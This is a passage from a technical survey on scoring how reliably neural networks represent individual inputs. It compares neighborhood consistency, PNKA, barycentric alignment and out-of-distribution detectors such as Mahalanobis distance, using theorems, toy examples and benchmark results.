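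The proof uses the fact that a later layer can undo a rotation or any other invertible linear map. If two models differ only by such a map, the first model's best head, adjusted to undo the map, is also the best head for the second. If the second model had a better one, reversing the adjustment would give the first model a head better than its best, which is impossible. The two models therefore make identical predictions on every task.

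The coordinates of input 1 have a variance of 2 across the four-input example and its quarter-turned copy. Making both spaces a hundred times larger raises the variance to 20,000, but the predictions still match. The proof assumes only that the permitted heads can absorb a linear map, which linear heads can do. If all representations have length 1, the variance has an upper limit, but the argument is otherwise the same.

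Trained networks show a milder version of this effect. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes each input by its proximity to fixed anchor inputs instead of by its coordinates. This removed much of the disagreement among the models in a collection and lowered the measured uncertainty.

The opposite error is also possible. Park and colleagues imagine a fox that lies among dogs in one model and among cats in another. If its coordinates happened to be the same in both, their variance would be zero even though the models relate the fox to different animals.

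### Neighborhood consistency

Park and colleagues avoid both errors by comparing neighbors. Their score, *neighborhood consistency*, takes four steps:

1. Draw a reference set from the data used to train the models.
2. In each of M models, find the input's k nearest reference inputs.
3. For every pair of models, compute the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of neighbors.
4. Add up the results and divide by M².

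There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the highest possible score is (M − 1)/(2M), which is 0.45 for ten models. This limit does not affect the ranking of inputs.

Park and colleagues also considered comparing the full list of distances to the reference inputs, but thought it could carry too much information. They rejected counting every reference input within a fixed distance because the scale of a representation space is arbitrary, which makes a suitable distance hard to choose. Using the k nearest neighbors avoids this problem, but weakens the link between the score and the theorems that motivate it.

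### When a close neighbor guarantees agreement

The main theorem concerns a test input x and a reference input r that lies within a distance ε of x in every model. It assumes that the heads are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that moving a representation by some distance changes a head's output by at most L times that distance. If σ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions for r, then

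variance of the predictions for x ≤ (√2 Lε + σ)²

The proof compares the predictions that models i and j make for x. Model i's prediction for x is within Lε of its prediction for r, and the same holds for model j. The two models' predictions for x can therefore differ by at most 2Lε more than their predictions for r do. Averaging over all pairs of models gives the bound. The proof never compares coordinates between models, because it compares x with r within each model.

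The bound is informative only if r is close enough that √2 Lε + σ is below 0.5. On a task with two classes, the predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can never exceed 0.5. If L is 1 and the models agree perfectly on r, ε must be below 0.354. For representations of length 1, this means a cosine similarity above about 0.94 in every model. If L is 10, the cosine similarity must exceed 0.999.

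Neighborhood consistency does not measure this closeness, because every input has k nearest neighbors, however far away they are. In the example with inputs a, b, c and d, a new input at (100, 0) in both spaces has the same two nearest neighbors in each, a and b. Its neighbor sets match perfectly, but both neighbors are 98 units away and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the new input.

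The 2026 version adds a converse. Suppose the models' predictions differ by at most σ on every reference input, and no reference input is close to x in all the spaces. Then x is out of distribution (far from every reference input in every space), unreliable (some pair of models makes predictions for x that differ by more than σ), or both.

This result needs the stronger assumption that moving a representation also changes each head's output by at least m times the distance moved, for some m above zero. The proof shows that if x is reliable and lies within ε of a reference input in one space, it lies within (Lε + 2σ)/m of that input in every space. With L = 1, m = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, this distance is 2. Two representations of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so in this case the bound holds whether or not x is reliable.

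Park and colleagues give linear heads as an example that meets the stronger assumption, but only linear heads that lose no dimensions meet it. A head that turns 512 activations into ten class scores must map many different representations to the same scores, so m is zero. Classifiers are supposed to do this. Two models might both separate cats from dogs perfectly but spread the cats out in unrelated ways. A cat could then have no consistent neighbour, even though both models label it correctly and with the same confidence.

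| Assumption | Result that uses it | Can one check it before choosing a task? |
|---|---|---|
| One reference input is close to x in every space | Main theorem | Yes, by measuring distances |
| The models agree on that reference input | Main theorem | No, because this depends on the task |
| A head's output changes by at most L times the distance | Both | No, but a trained head's weights give an upper limit |
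| The models agree on every reference input | Converse | No |
| A head's output changes by at least m times the distance | Converse | Partly: it always fails for linear heads with fewer outputs than inputs |

Since nobody can identify a reliable reference input in advance, Park and colleagues count many neighbors in the hope that at least one is reliable. A larger k makes this more likely but also includes more distant neighbors. The theorems explain why shared neighbors might indicate reliability, but they don't guarantee reliability at any particular score, so whether the score works has to be tested empirically.

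### Tests on image models

Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with three methods that need no labels: SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. For each combination of method, architecture and training set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. They used 5,000 reference images and k = 100. To measure reliability, they trained a linear head to distinguish each pair of classes. With ten classes, this gives 45 tasks, nine of which apply to any given image.

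They compared neighborhood consistency with three simpler scores: the distance to the nearest reference image, the length of the representation, and the variance of its coordinates across models. They measured success by Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The table shows the correlations with reliability for ResNet-18, using the Brier score. Positive values mean a score works as intended.

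| Training method | Images | Neighborhood consistency | Nearest distance | Length | Coordinate variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| BYOL | CIFAR-100 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| MoCo | CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| MoCo | CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

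Neighborhood consistency did best in every row. It also did best with ResNet-50, except for MoCo on CIFAR-10, where the nearest distance reached 0.34 and neighborhood consistency 0.32. Coordinate variance barely predicted reliability, and the relationship was often the reverse of the expected one, as the counterexample would suggest.

The correlations are still modest. A τ of 0.33 means that the score puts about two thirds of image pairs in the right order, compared with half by guessing. This is enough to find groups of images with a higher risk of error, but a single image's score is only weak evidence of whether its representation is reliable.

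In these tests, the heads used the same kind of images that the networks were trained on. Park and colleagues also trained networks on TinyImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The correlations with the Brier score fell to between 0.01 and 0.16, and the length of the representation did better than neighborhood consistency in 7 of the 18 comparisons. They suggest that length is good at detecting unusual images, whose representations are more likely to be unreliable after such a change.

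They describe their score's correlations as consistently positive, unlike those of the simpler scores, and this holds for the two-class tasks. But when a single head had to choose among all ten classes of STL-10, the correlations were slightly negative for the networks trained with BYOL (−0.003 for ResNet-18 and −0.023 for ResNet-50).

The score generally outperformed the others even with two networks and improved with more. It worked best with k around 100, or 2 percent of the reference set.

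### Adding noise to one model's weights

Most users have only one embedding model. For them, Park and colleagues propose adding random noise to the model's weights to make slightly altered copies, then computing neighborhood consistency across the copies. An input gets a low score if its neighbors differ a lot from copy to copy.

The scores depend on the amount of noise. If there is too little, the copies are nearly identical and every input gets the highest score, while too much makes the neighbours random and every score approaches zero. Park and colleagues try 21 noise levels and keep the one at which the scores of the training images vary most. This requires no labels, and on familiar kinds of images the correlation with the Brier score was between 0.005 and 0.05 lower than when they used labels to choose the best level.

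The single-model version reached correlations of 0.12 to 0.32 in these tests. It outperformed the nearest distance and the length of the representation in 11 of 12 comparisons. For SimCLR, Park and colleagues also tried noise restricted to directions that change the training loss. This improved all the results on familiar images, but on new datasets it improved results only for ResNet-50 and slightly worsened them for ResNet-18.

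A version of the main theorem covers the noisy copies, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained networks, because the copies all come from one training run. If that run taught the model to group wolves with huskies because both appear in snow, a little noise is unlikely to separate them, so a wolf will probably keep its husky neighbours in every copy. A network trained from a different starting point might group them differently.

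### When models have different goals

The ten networks in each of Park and colleagues' ensembles had the same training method and data, so there was no obvious reason for good representations of the same input to have different neighbours. Models with different purposes can place an input near different neighbours and still both represent it well. For example, a model that learns to match photographs with captions may place a drawing of a dog near photographs of dogs, while one that learns from visual form alone may place it near other drawings.

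*To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) derives a limit on overlap from this idea. For each input, it treats a training objective as assigning every reference input a probability of being a neighbour. Let γ be the total variation distance between the two objectives' probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Even if both models reach their objectives perfectly, the input's neighbour overlap cannot exceed 1 − γ, apart from a small correction. If γ is 0.6, more training cannot raise the overlap above about 0.4.

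Overlap can still be useful for comparing such models. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters to connect 72 pairs of vision and language models. Pairs with higher average overlap before this training were better at finding the right caption for an image afterwards, with a correlation of 0.84 on one standard test. But this result is about pairs of models. For a single input, low overlap can mean that at least one model represents the input poorly, or only that the models' different objectives led them to represent different features of it.

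### Predicting disagreement from one model

In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) study disagreement between models of this more varied kind. They use six vision models, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They ask whether one model's representation of an image reveals how much the other models will disagree with it.

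They pick one model as the *anchor* and use its representations to find an image's 50 nearest neighbours among the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also find the image's neighbours in each comparison model, measure how much each set overlaps with the anchor's, and average the results. They then train a small network to predict this average from the anchor's representation of the image alone. The trained network needs neither the other models nor the reference images.

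On 100,000 test images, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on which of the six models was the anchor. The prediction accounts for roughly half to three fifths of the variation in measured agreement between images. Changing the number of comparison models from two to five made little difference. The predictor's design mattered more, as a simpler two-layer network reached only 0.49 to 0.54.

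Ma and colleagues then applied the predictor for CLIP to other images without retraining it:

| Test images | Correlation |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected to match ImageNet (three versions) | 0.71–0.72 |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes | 0.51 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.41–0.66 |
| ImageNet with the mildest added noise | 0.73 |
| ImageNet with the strongest added noise | 0.39 |

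EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, had the lowest value of the nine datasets. The reference images still came from ImageNet, so agreement for a satellite image only shows whether the models place it near the same everyday photographs. It is unclear how much this matters for a task such as telling forests from farmland.

To test whether disagreement is linked to errors, Ma and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations for each of the nine datasets. Images with higher measured disagreement tended to have worse Brier scores, with an average τ of 0.18. The correlation was slightly stronger for predicted disagreement, with an average τ of 0.21 and a range from 0.08 for EuroSAT to 0.40 for photographs of food. A τ of 0.21 corresponds to ranking about 60 percent of image pairs in the same order as their Brier scores.

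In a separate analysis of 10,000 images, Ma and colleagues compared neighbour agreement with the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on three of the models. All three classifiers were right for 68.3 percent of the images with an agreement of at least 0.40, but for only 24.1 percent of those below 0.10. At least one classifier was still wrong on nearly a third of the images with high agreement.

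### What the predictor may have learned

Disagreement between models can be predicted from the representation of just one of them. This could be partly because the anchor's own neighbors enter into the measured agreement. For instance, an image in a sparse region of CLIP's space may have neighbors that other models are unlikely to share. Ma and colleagues tested this by using CLIP's representation to predict the agreement among three other models. The correlation was lower but still 0.58, so some of what makes models disagree must be a property of the images.

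One such property is ambiguity. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a single frozen vision model to predict which images the model's classifier would get most wrong. Its predictions transferred well to 11 of 12 new datasets. Given one image that human annotators had found ambiguous and one that was clear, the network predicted higher uncertainty for the ambiguous one about 70 percent of the time. Blurring an image or covering parts of it also raised the predicted uncertainty.

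Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that their network detects uncertainty caused by the data, such as by a blurred or cluttered picture, rather than gaps in what the model knows. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because on unfamiliar data the uncertainty from gaps in knowledge could be high everywhere and mask the uncertainty caused by the data. It is a disadvantage for someone who wants to know whether a model has learned to handle a new kind of input.

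Ma and colleagues' predictor may have learned something similar. This would explain why CLIP can predict disagreement among other models, and why predicted disagreement tracks errors slightly better than measured disagreement does. Ma and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for the second result, that training filters out noise in the measured values. The predictor could also be identifying an image's class and returning the typical agreement for that class. Computing the correlation within each class would test this. As with PNKA, it would also be useful to know whether disagreement predicts errors that the classifier's confidence does not.

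The predictor's output for a new image depends only on the anchor's representation, so it is not an independent check on that representation. Two images that CLIP places at the same point get the same predicted agreement. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog until CLIP represents it exactly like an ordinary cat. The predictor returns the value for an ordinary cat, which may well be high. DINOv2 might still place the photograph among dogs, but one has to run DINOv2 to find out.

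The predictor's advantage is that it needs less time and storage. It took 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 21 for the faster of two neighbour searches, and needed 5 megabytes of storage instead of about 10,000. The timings also exclude running the comparison models, which the predictor doesn't require. One could therefore use it to decide which images to send to the other models, as long as one also sends a random sample of the rest, because the predictor cannot flag an abnormal image that its own model represents like a normal one.

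## How much does an input's score depend on the other inputs?

An input's PNKA score can change considerably when the reference set changes, even if both models represent the input as before. In the example with inputs a, b, c and d, adding the distant inputs e and f raised input a's score from 0.941 to 0.989. The sum of squares is now 88 for the matching unit and 4 for the other, so the matching unit has more weight and the score is (88 × 2²) / (88 × 2² + 4 × 1²) = 352/356.

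### Scores from different test sets

Other additions can lower the score or change the order of the inputs. Suppose that, instead of e and f, we add two inputs to the original four, at (0, 3) and (0, −3) in space Y. In space Z, they either keep these positions or swap them.

| Reference set | PNKA of a and b | PNKA of c and d |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| With e and f | 0.989 | 0.989 |
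| With two inputs that stay in place | 0.953 | 0.535 |
| With two inputs that trade places | 0.535 | 0.953 |

The original four inputs did not determine which pair had moved between the spaces, but adding the new inputs does. If the new inputs trade places, the second unit appears to have changed sign, so c and d fit the overall pattern and a and b do not. Moving the new inputs far enough out brings a's score arbitrarily close to −1.

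A fixed threshold can therefore accept or reject the same input depending on what else is in the set. A cutoff of 0.95 would reject input a in the original set but accept it once e and f are added. Reporting each input's rank instead of its raw score would correct for e and f, which affect all four original inputs equally, but not for additions that change their order.

The same problem affects the cutoff of 0.85 that Kolling and colleagues used for their image classifiers. In the simplified model with ten equally spaced classes, an image scores about 0.85 if it lies at the center of the cats in one network and a little over a third of the way to the dogs in the other. If the test set contained only cats and dogs, the same image would score 1. All the reference images would then lie at two points, so the score would depend only on which side of the midpoint the image falls in each network.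 An image just past the midpoint in the second network would score −1.

Kolling and colleagues' experiment with blurred and warped images also changed the reference set, because the altered images were part of it. Scores for altered and unaltered images can still be compared fairly within this mixed set, but an unaltered photograph's score there cannot be compared with its score in the original set.

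Scores based on neighbors also depend on the other inputs, but in a different way. Adding e and f leaves a's neighbor overlap at k = 2 unchanged at 0.5, because both lie farther from a than its two nearest neighbors do. Two new inputs very close to a in both spaces would become its two nearest neighbors in each and raise the overlap to 1.

### Stimuli on which models agree

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) developed a method for choosing sentences and images by how much models agree on them. They used it to assemble high-agreement and low-agreement sets for brain research. Models matched brain responses better on the high-agreement sets than on the low-agreement sets. The researchers conclude that high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations.

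Part of this result is expected, since two models that represent a set of stimuli very differently cannot both closely match the same brain. The result for the high-agreement sets is more informative, because models could agree with one another on features that brains lack.

Saha and colleagues object to treating agreement as a property of the individual stimulus. Whether a sentence counts as high-agreement depends on the pool it was selected from, so the same sentence could receive the opposite label in another pool. The table above shows how this can happen with PNKA, since input a is among the best matched inputs with one pair of added inputs and among the worst matched with the other. The objection does not undermine the comparison with brains, which concerns whole sets of stimuli, but it does mean that models may not agree on a high-agreement sentence in a different experiment.

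### Aligning many models first

Saha and colleagues propose *barycentric alignment* to remove this dependence. A barycenter is an average position, and the method rotates the representations of many models toward a common average. It has a training stage (steps 1 to 4) and a scoring stage (step 5):

1. Run the same training stimuli through all N models. If some layers have fewer units than others, add zeros to their representations until all have the same length.
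2. Average the representations of each stimulus over the models. These averages form a template.
3. For each model, find the rotation or reflection that brings its representations closest to the template, as measured by the sum of squared distances.
4. Recompute the template from the rotated representations, and repeat step 3 until the template barely changes.
5. Run a new stimulus through every model, apply each model's stored rotation, and average the cosine between the results over all pairs of models.

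If yᵢ is the new stimulus's representation in model i, written as a row, and Tᵢ is that model's rotation, the score is

S = Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(yᵢTᵢ, yⱼTⱼ) / (N(N − 1))

Saha and colleagues call this the instance-level representational consistency score. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the rotated representations point in the same direction. Unlike PNKA, it gives one number for a group of models.

For two models, the method is closely related to PNKA. The table YᵀZ from the PNKA formula equals USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and S contains only strengths, one for each pair of matched directions. The best alignment is UVᵀ, which keeps the matching and discards the strengths. Adding e and f to the four-input example changes only a strength, so it would not affect the alignment.

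Saha and colleagues tested the alignment by checking whether a stimulus in one model is nearest to the same stimulus in another. For vision models, they fitted the rotations on 45,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and tested them on the other 5,000. For language models, they used six-word English sentences and held out 300. The table shows how often the nearest match was correct, with the range across the models in each group.

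| Group of models | Held-out stimuli | Correct nearest match | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 image classifiers of various designs | 5,000 images | 64–87% | 0.02% |
| 5 ResNets of different depths | 5,000 images | 98.8–99.6% | 0.02% |
| 12 language models | 300 sentences | 55–97% | 0.33% |

These accuracies also depend on the other inputs, since finding one sentence among 300 is easier than finding one image among 5,000. A match is correct as long as no other input is closer, so correct matches are possible even when the models agree only loosely. Among the 21 image classifiers, the average correlation between matching coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53.

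The method can also connect image models with text models. Saha and colleagues aligned two vision models and two language models using 800 captioned photographs, then tested the alignment on 200 more. Given a caption, the nearest image was the right one 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for CLIP. Given an image, CLIP did better at finding the caption, with 58.0 percent against 41.5 percent. The difference when finding images amounts to three captions, but coming close to CLIP is notable for a rotation fitted on 800 pairs.

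### Which inputs get high scores

The scores were highly correlated across groups of vision models. Images on which convolutional networks (an older type of image model, including ResNets) disagreed tended to be ones on which vision transformers also disagreed. The same was true of supervised models, which learn with labels, and self-supervised models, which learn without them. Some of the groups share models, which raises the correlation, but the convolutional networks and the transformers share none. The correlations between families of language models were moderate.

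Scores from groups of networks with random weights were largely uncorrelated with those from trained vision models. For language models, the correlation was weakly positive. The scores therefore depend on what the models have learned, not only on the pixels and the network design.

Images with high scores tended to be *prototypical*, meaning close to the average representation of their category. Photographs with low scores were often cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Scores were also higher when more models gave an image the same label, whether or not the label was correct. Kolling and colleagues found a similar pattern with PNKA. But the scores had no significant relation to how easily people remember, name or recognize the pictured objects.

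Sentences describing ordinary scenes and actions scored high, while technical statements, fragments and web text scored low. The best single predictor of a sentence's score was its probability under a language model, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after accounting for other properties such as word frequency. This correlation is weak, so most of the variation between sentences remains unexplained.

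Prototypical inputs might score high partly because of how the method fits the rotations. Each rotation minimizes the total error over the training stimuli, so it fits best along directions in which many of them vary strongly. An unusual image may depend on other directions, where the fit is poor. Its low score would then reflect poor alignment as well as any real disagreement between the models.

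### Is the alignment score independent of the other inputs?

Saha and colleagues describe their score as independent of the surrounding stimulus set. Once the rotations are fixed, an image does get the same score whether one tests it alone or with thousands of others. They criticize PNKA because new stimuli require recomputing the Gram matrices, but a PNKA score is also independent of the other test images if one stores the averages and covariance tables of a fixed reference set. Both scores still depend on the inputs used to prepare them, which determine the rotations in one method and the stored averages and tables in the other.

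The original four-input example shows how the training stimuli can determine an alignment score. Because the second units of Y and Z are uncorrelated, flipping the second unit of Z fits the data as well as leaving it unchanged. Inputs a and b score 1 and c and d score 0.6 without the flip, and these scores swap with it. Adding inputs at (0, 3) and (0, −3) to the training stimuli makes one alignment fit better than the other. If the added inputs have the same positions in Y and Z, the best alignment leaves the unit unchanged and a scores 1. If their positions are swapped in Z, the best alignment flips the unit and a scores 0.6.

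An exact tie is unlikely with thousands of training images, but a near tie is likely along any direction in which those images hardly vary. The earlier example is an extreme case, where the new input has values of 100 in Y and −100 in Z on a third unit that is zero for all the other inputs. PNKA ignores that unit, but an alignment has to either flip its sign or not, and both choices fit the training inputs equally well. The new input scores close to 1 with the flip and close to −1 without it.

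Saha and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They scored photographs of birds using rotations fitted only on birds, then using rotations fitted on all kinds of images. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, so adding unrelated categories did little harm. But when they left birds out of the training images, the birds' scores were largely uncorrelated with those from rotations that had included birds. The same happened when they left out all animals. They conclude that the method does not generalize reliably to stimuli far from the training set.

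Even the high correlation in the first check does not show that the scores kept the same values. If every bird's score rose by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but many birds could cross a fixed threshold.

Saha and colleagues also applied rotations fitted on ImageNet to THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 photographs of objects, and compared the scores from different groups of models. The pattern of correlations between groups was almost the same as for ImageNet, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the two patterns. They call this strong generalization to out-of-distribution data. The result shows that groups of models agree with each other to a similar extent on both collections, but it doesn't show that any particular photograph would have the same score if the rotations had been fitted on THINGS. Both collections also consist mainly of photographs of recognizable things,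 so THINGS is a milder test than removing all the birds.

The score also depends on which transformations one allows. Saha and colleagues allow rotations and reflections by default but mention that one could allow only reorderings of the units. Suppose one representation places four inputs at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second is the same set of points rotated by a quarter turn. Every input scores 1 if rotations are allowed. If only reorderings are allowed, the best alignment swaps the two units and gives inputs 1 and 2 a score of 1 and inputs 3 and 4 a score of −1.

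An image's score also depends on which models are compared, because it averages agreement over pairs of models. Suppose two models agree perfectly on an image and a third represents it at right angles to both. The score is 1/3. Adding two more models that agree with the first two raises it to 0.6, although the original three have not changed. The correlations between groups of vision models suggest that the choice of models often has little effect on how images rank. But when Saha and colleagues treated brain regions of four people as the models, the resulting scores had little correlation with those from ResNets, and scores from early visual regions correlated only weakly with scores from later ones.

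### The choice of inputs and the choice of measure

If scores depend on the other inputs, switching to a better measure may not help much. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compares how the choice of measure and the choice of inputs affect whole-set similarity scores for speech models. The study used vowels because phoneticians can measure how vowels relate to one another without relying on any model, from the two lowest resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. These measurements were the standard for judging 27 sets of representations in 15 languages.

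They asked how much better pretrained speech models match this standard than spectral features, which a fixed formula computes from the sound. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, the difference was 0.0545. When they repeated the comparison with random sets of five categories, the differences for any two sets were 0.146 apart on average. If the differences are roughly normally distributed around 0.0545, the spectral features would match the standard better in about a third of the sets. Using only sets as spread out as the vowels of real languages removed only about a fifth of the variation between sets.

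By contrast, RSA, CKA and a rotation-based measure ranked the 27 representations similarly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, and all three scored the pretrained models higher by a similar margin. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average difference by only 0.005.

Rankings depended less on the choice of categories than the sizes of the differences did. For the 16 non-control sets of representations, the rankings from two random selections of 14 English categories had a correlation of 0.84, higher than the 0.64 between RSA and the rotation measure on the same language. With five categories, the correlation fell to 0.31. Some of this drop is due to overlap, since two random selections of 14 out of 28 categories share seven on average, while two selections of five usually share at most one. The evidence is therefore strong that inputs matter more than measures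 for the size of a difference, but for rankings this holds only with small sets of categories.

These results concern averages over vowel categories, and image researchers usually have much larger reference sets, though even a large set can be unrepresentative. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections and found that the similarity between two models often changed from one collection to another. Pairs with intermediate similarity varied most, and the pattern was similar with two versions of CKA and with RSA. Self-supervised models had more consistent similarities across collections than image classifiers or models trained on images and text.

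The same study had found that CKA barely changed between random subsets of 10,000 images from one collection. Together, the two results suggest that the kind of images in a reference set matters more than the particular images drawn. Resampling the same collection will not reveal this dependence. Checking a single input's score would require recomputing it with different kinds of reference sets, such as one with many inputs similar to it and one with few. If the score is low with one set and high with another, the low score alone is not good evidence that the models represent the input differently.

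## How do these scores differ from out-of-distribution scoring?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how unusual an input is more directly than similarity scores do. An OOD score needs only one representation space and rates how far an input lies from the model's training data. A similarity score such as PNKA compares two spaces and rates how alike they place the input. A low similarity score is therefore not a reliable sign that an input is unusual, since an input in the middle of the training data can have a PNKA of 0 and one far from all of it can have a PNKA of 1.

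### Distance, neighbors and confidence

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the average of the known data, relative to how much those data vary in each direction. If h is the input's representation, written as a row, μ the average representation and Σ the covariance matrix, the distance is

d(h) = √( (h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ )

For a classifier, the score is usually the distance from the input to the nearest class average. This works best if the representations of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of the same shape. The method's performance varies a lot between models. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to representations of very different lengths, which violate the assumption. Scaling every representation to length 1 before computing the averages and distances consistently improved detection across 44 models.

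The distance to the k-th nearest training input requires no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all representations to length 1 and compute

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z is the scaled representation and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest training input. They flag an input if this distance exceeds a threshold chosen so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and k = 50, an average of 29 percent of the images from five unfamiliar collections also passed. For Mahalanobis distance, the average was 38 percent, but it ranged from 6 percent for one collection to 84 percent for another.

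Other scores use only the model's outputs. A classifier computes a score f_c for each class c and converts these scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the highest probability, and its *energy* is −log Σ_c exp(f_c). Low confidence or high energy counts as a sign of an unusual input. Adding the same amount to every class score changes the energy but not the confidence. With two classes, scores of (2, 0) and (10, 8) both give a confidence of 88 percent, but their energies are −2.1 and −10.1.

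Keenan and colleagues list results for these methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Each number is an AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. "Near" images resemble the training classes, and "far" images do not.

| Training and test images | Mahalanobis distance | k-th nearest neighbor | Energy | Confidence |
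|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.2 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 89.7 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 58.7 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 69.4 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 77.8 |

No score is best in every row. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found the same with 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. For convolutional networks, energy and the highest class score did best on near images, while scores based on representation geometry became more competitive on distant ones. For vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how badly a few principal components reconstruct a representation.

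Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a new model, based on how tightly its classes cluster. The best score on their predicted shortlist closed 55 to 80 percent of the gap between the best single fixed score and the ideal choice. Part of this improvement came from having about eight scores to choose from, since random shortlists of the same length closed 30 to 61 percent of the gap. On ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

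### Do OOD scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem lies in what a classifier learns, not in the choice of score. A classifier is trained to distinguish its training classes from one another, which doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

In one experiment, a network was trained to recognize only airplanes, cats and trucks, then given pictures of dogs. The dogs largely overlapped with the cats in its representation space, and a better distance measure can't recover a difference that the representations don't contain. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of only 53.7 percent.

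Another problem with output scores is that they measure the model's uncertainty about which known class to choose. This uncertainty can be high for a photograph that shows several objects, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of unfamiliar classes, output scores had an AUROC of only about 60 percent. Output scores also did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, because the models' confidence was as high for these as for familiar images.

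Larger models reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. To estimate the best achievable performance, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest model, a version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on the hardest test. A distance can detect patterns that a linear classifier can't, such as unfamiliar inputs that surround the familiar ones on all sides, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the representations.

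Their argument is strongest against treating an OOD score as a direct test of where an input came from. The scores can still be useful, since several AUROCs in the table are above 90 percent. But they will probably fail when the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones only in ways that did not matter for the training task.

### Two inputs that separate the scores

OOD scores and similarity scores can give opposite results even in the example with inputs a, b, c and d. In both spaces, the first unit has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, so the Mahalanobis distance from the overall average is √(y₁²/4 + y₂²). The table compares these four inputs with two new ones, which are scored against them.

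| Input | Mahalanobis distance in Y | Second space | PNKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or d | 1.41 | Z | 0.941 |
| New input at (0, 4) | 4 | Any rotated copy of Y | 1 |
| New input at (0, 1) | 1 | Z, also at (0, 1) | 0 |

The input at (0, 4) is almost three times as far from the average as the original inputs. Its PNKA is still 1, because rotating a space preserves every dot product. An input at (0, 4,000) would also score 1. A perfect similarity score therefore doesn't show that an input is near the data used to test the models.

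The input at (0, 1) is closer to the average than any of the original inputs. Its two nearest neighbors, a and c, are both at distance 2 in Y, while a's two nearest neighbors are at distances 2 and 4, so the input doesn't look unusual by that measure either. Its PNKA is 0 because it differs from the average only along the second unit, which is uncorrelated between the spaces.

Computing Mahalanobis distance in both spaces would not reveal this disagreement. The input is at distance 1 in both Y and Z, so the two OOD scores match. This shows that the input is about equally typical in both models, but not that it has the same relations to other inputs.

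These results partly reflect how the scores weight different directions. If λₖ is the sum of squares of the N reference inputs along principal component k and yₖ is the input's coordinate, then

squared Mahalanobis distance = N Σₖ yₖ² / λₖ

squared length of the PNKA profile = Σₖ λₖ yₖ²

A step of a given size adds most to Mahalanobis distance when it is along a low-variance direction, but it changes the PNKA profile most when it is along a high-variance direction. In the example, Mahalanobis distance gives the second unit four times the weight of the first, and PNKA does the reverse.

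Mahalanobis distance can therefore detect some inputs that PNKA misses. The earlier input, whose third unit was 100 in Y and −100 in Z, had a PNKA of 0.941 because that unit was zero for all the reference inputs. The covariance matrix has no inverse in this case, but adding 0.01 to each variance fixes that. The input's Mahalanobis distance is then about 1,000, which would be large enough to flag it.

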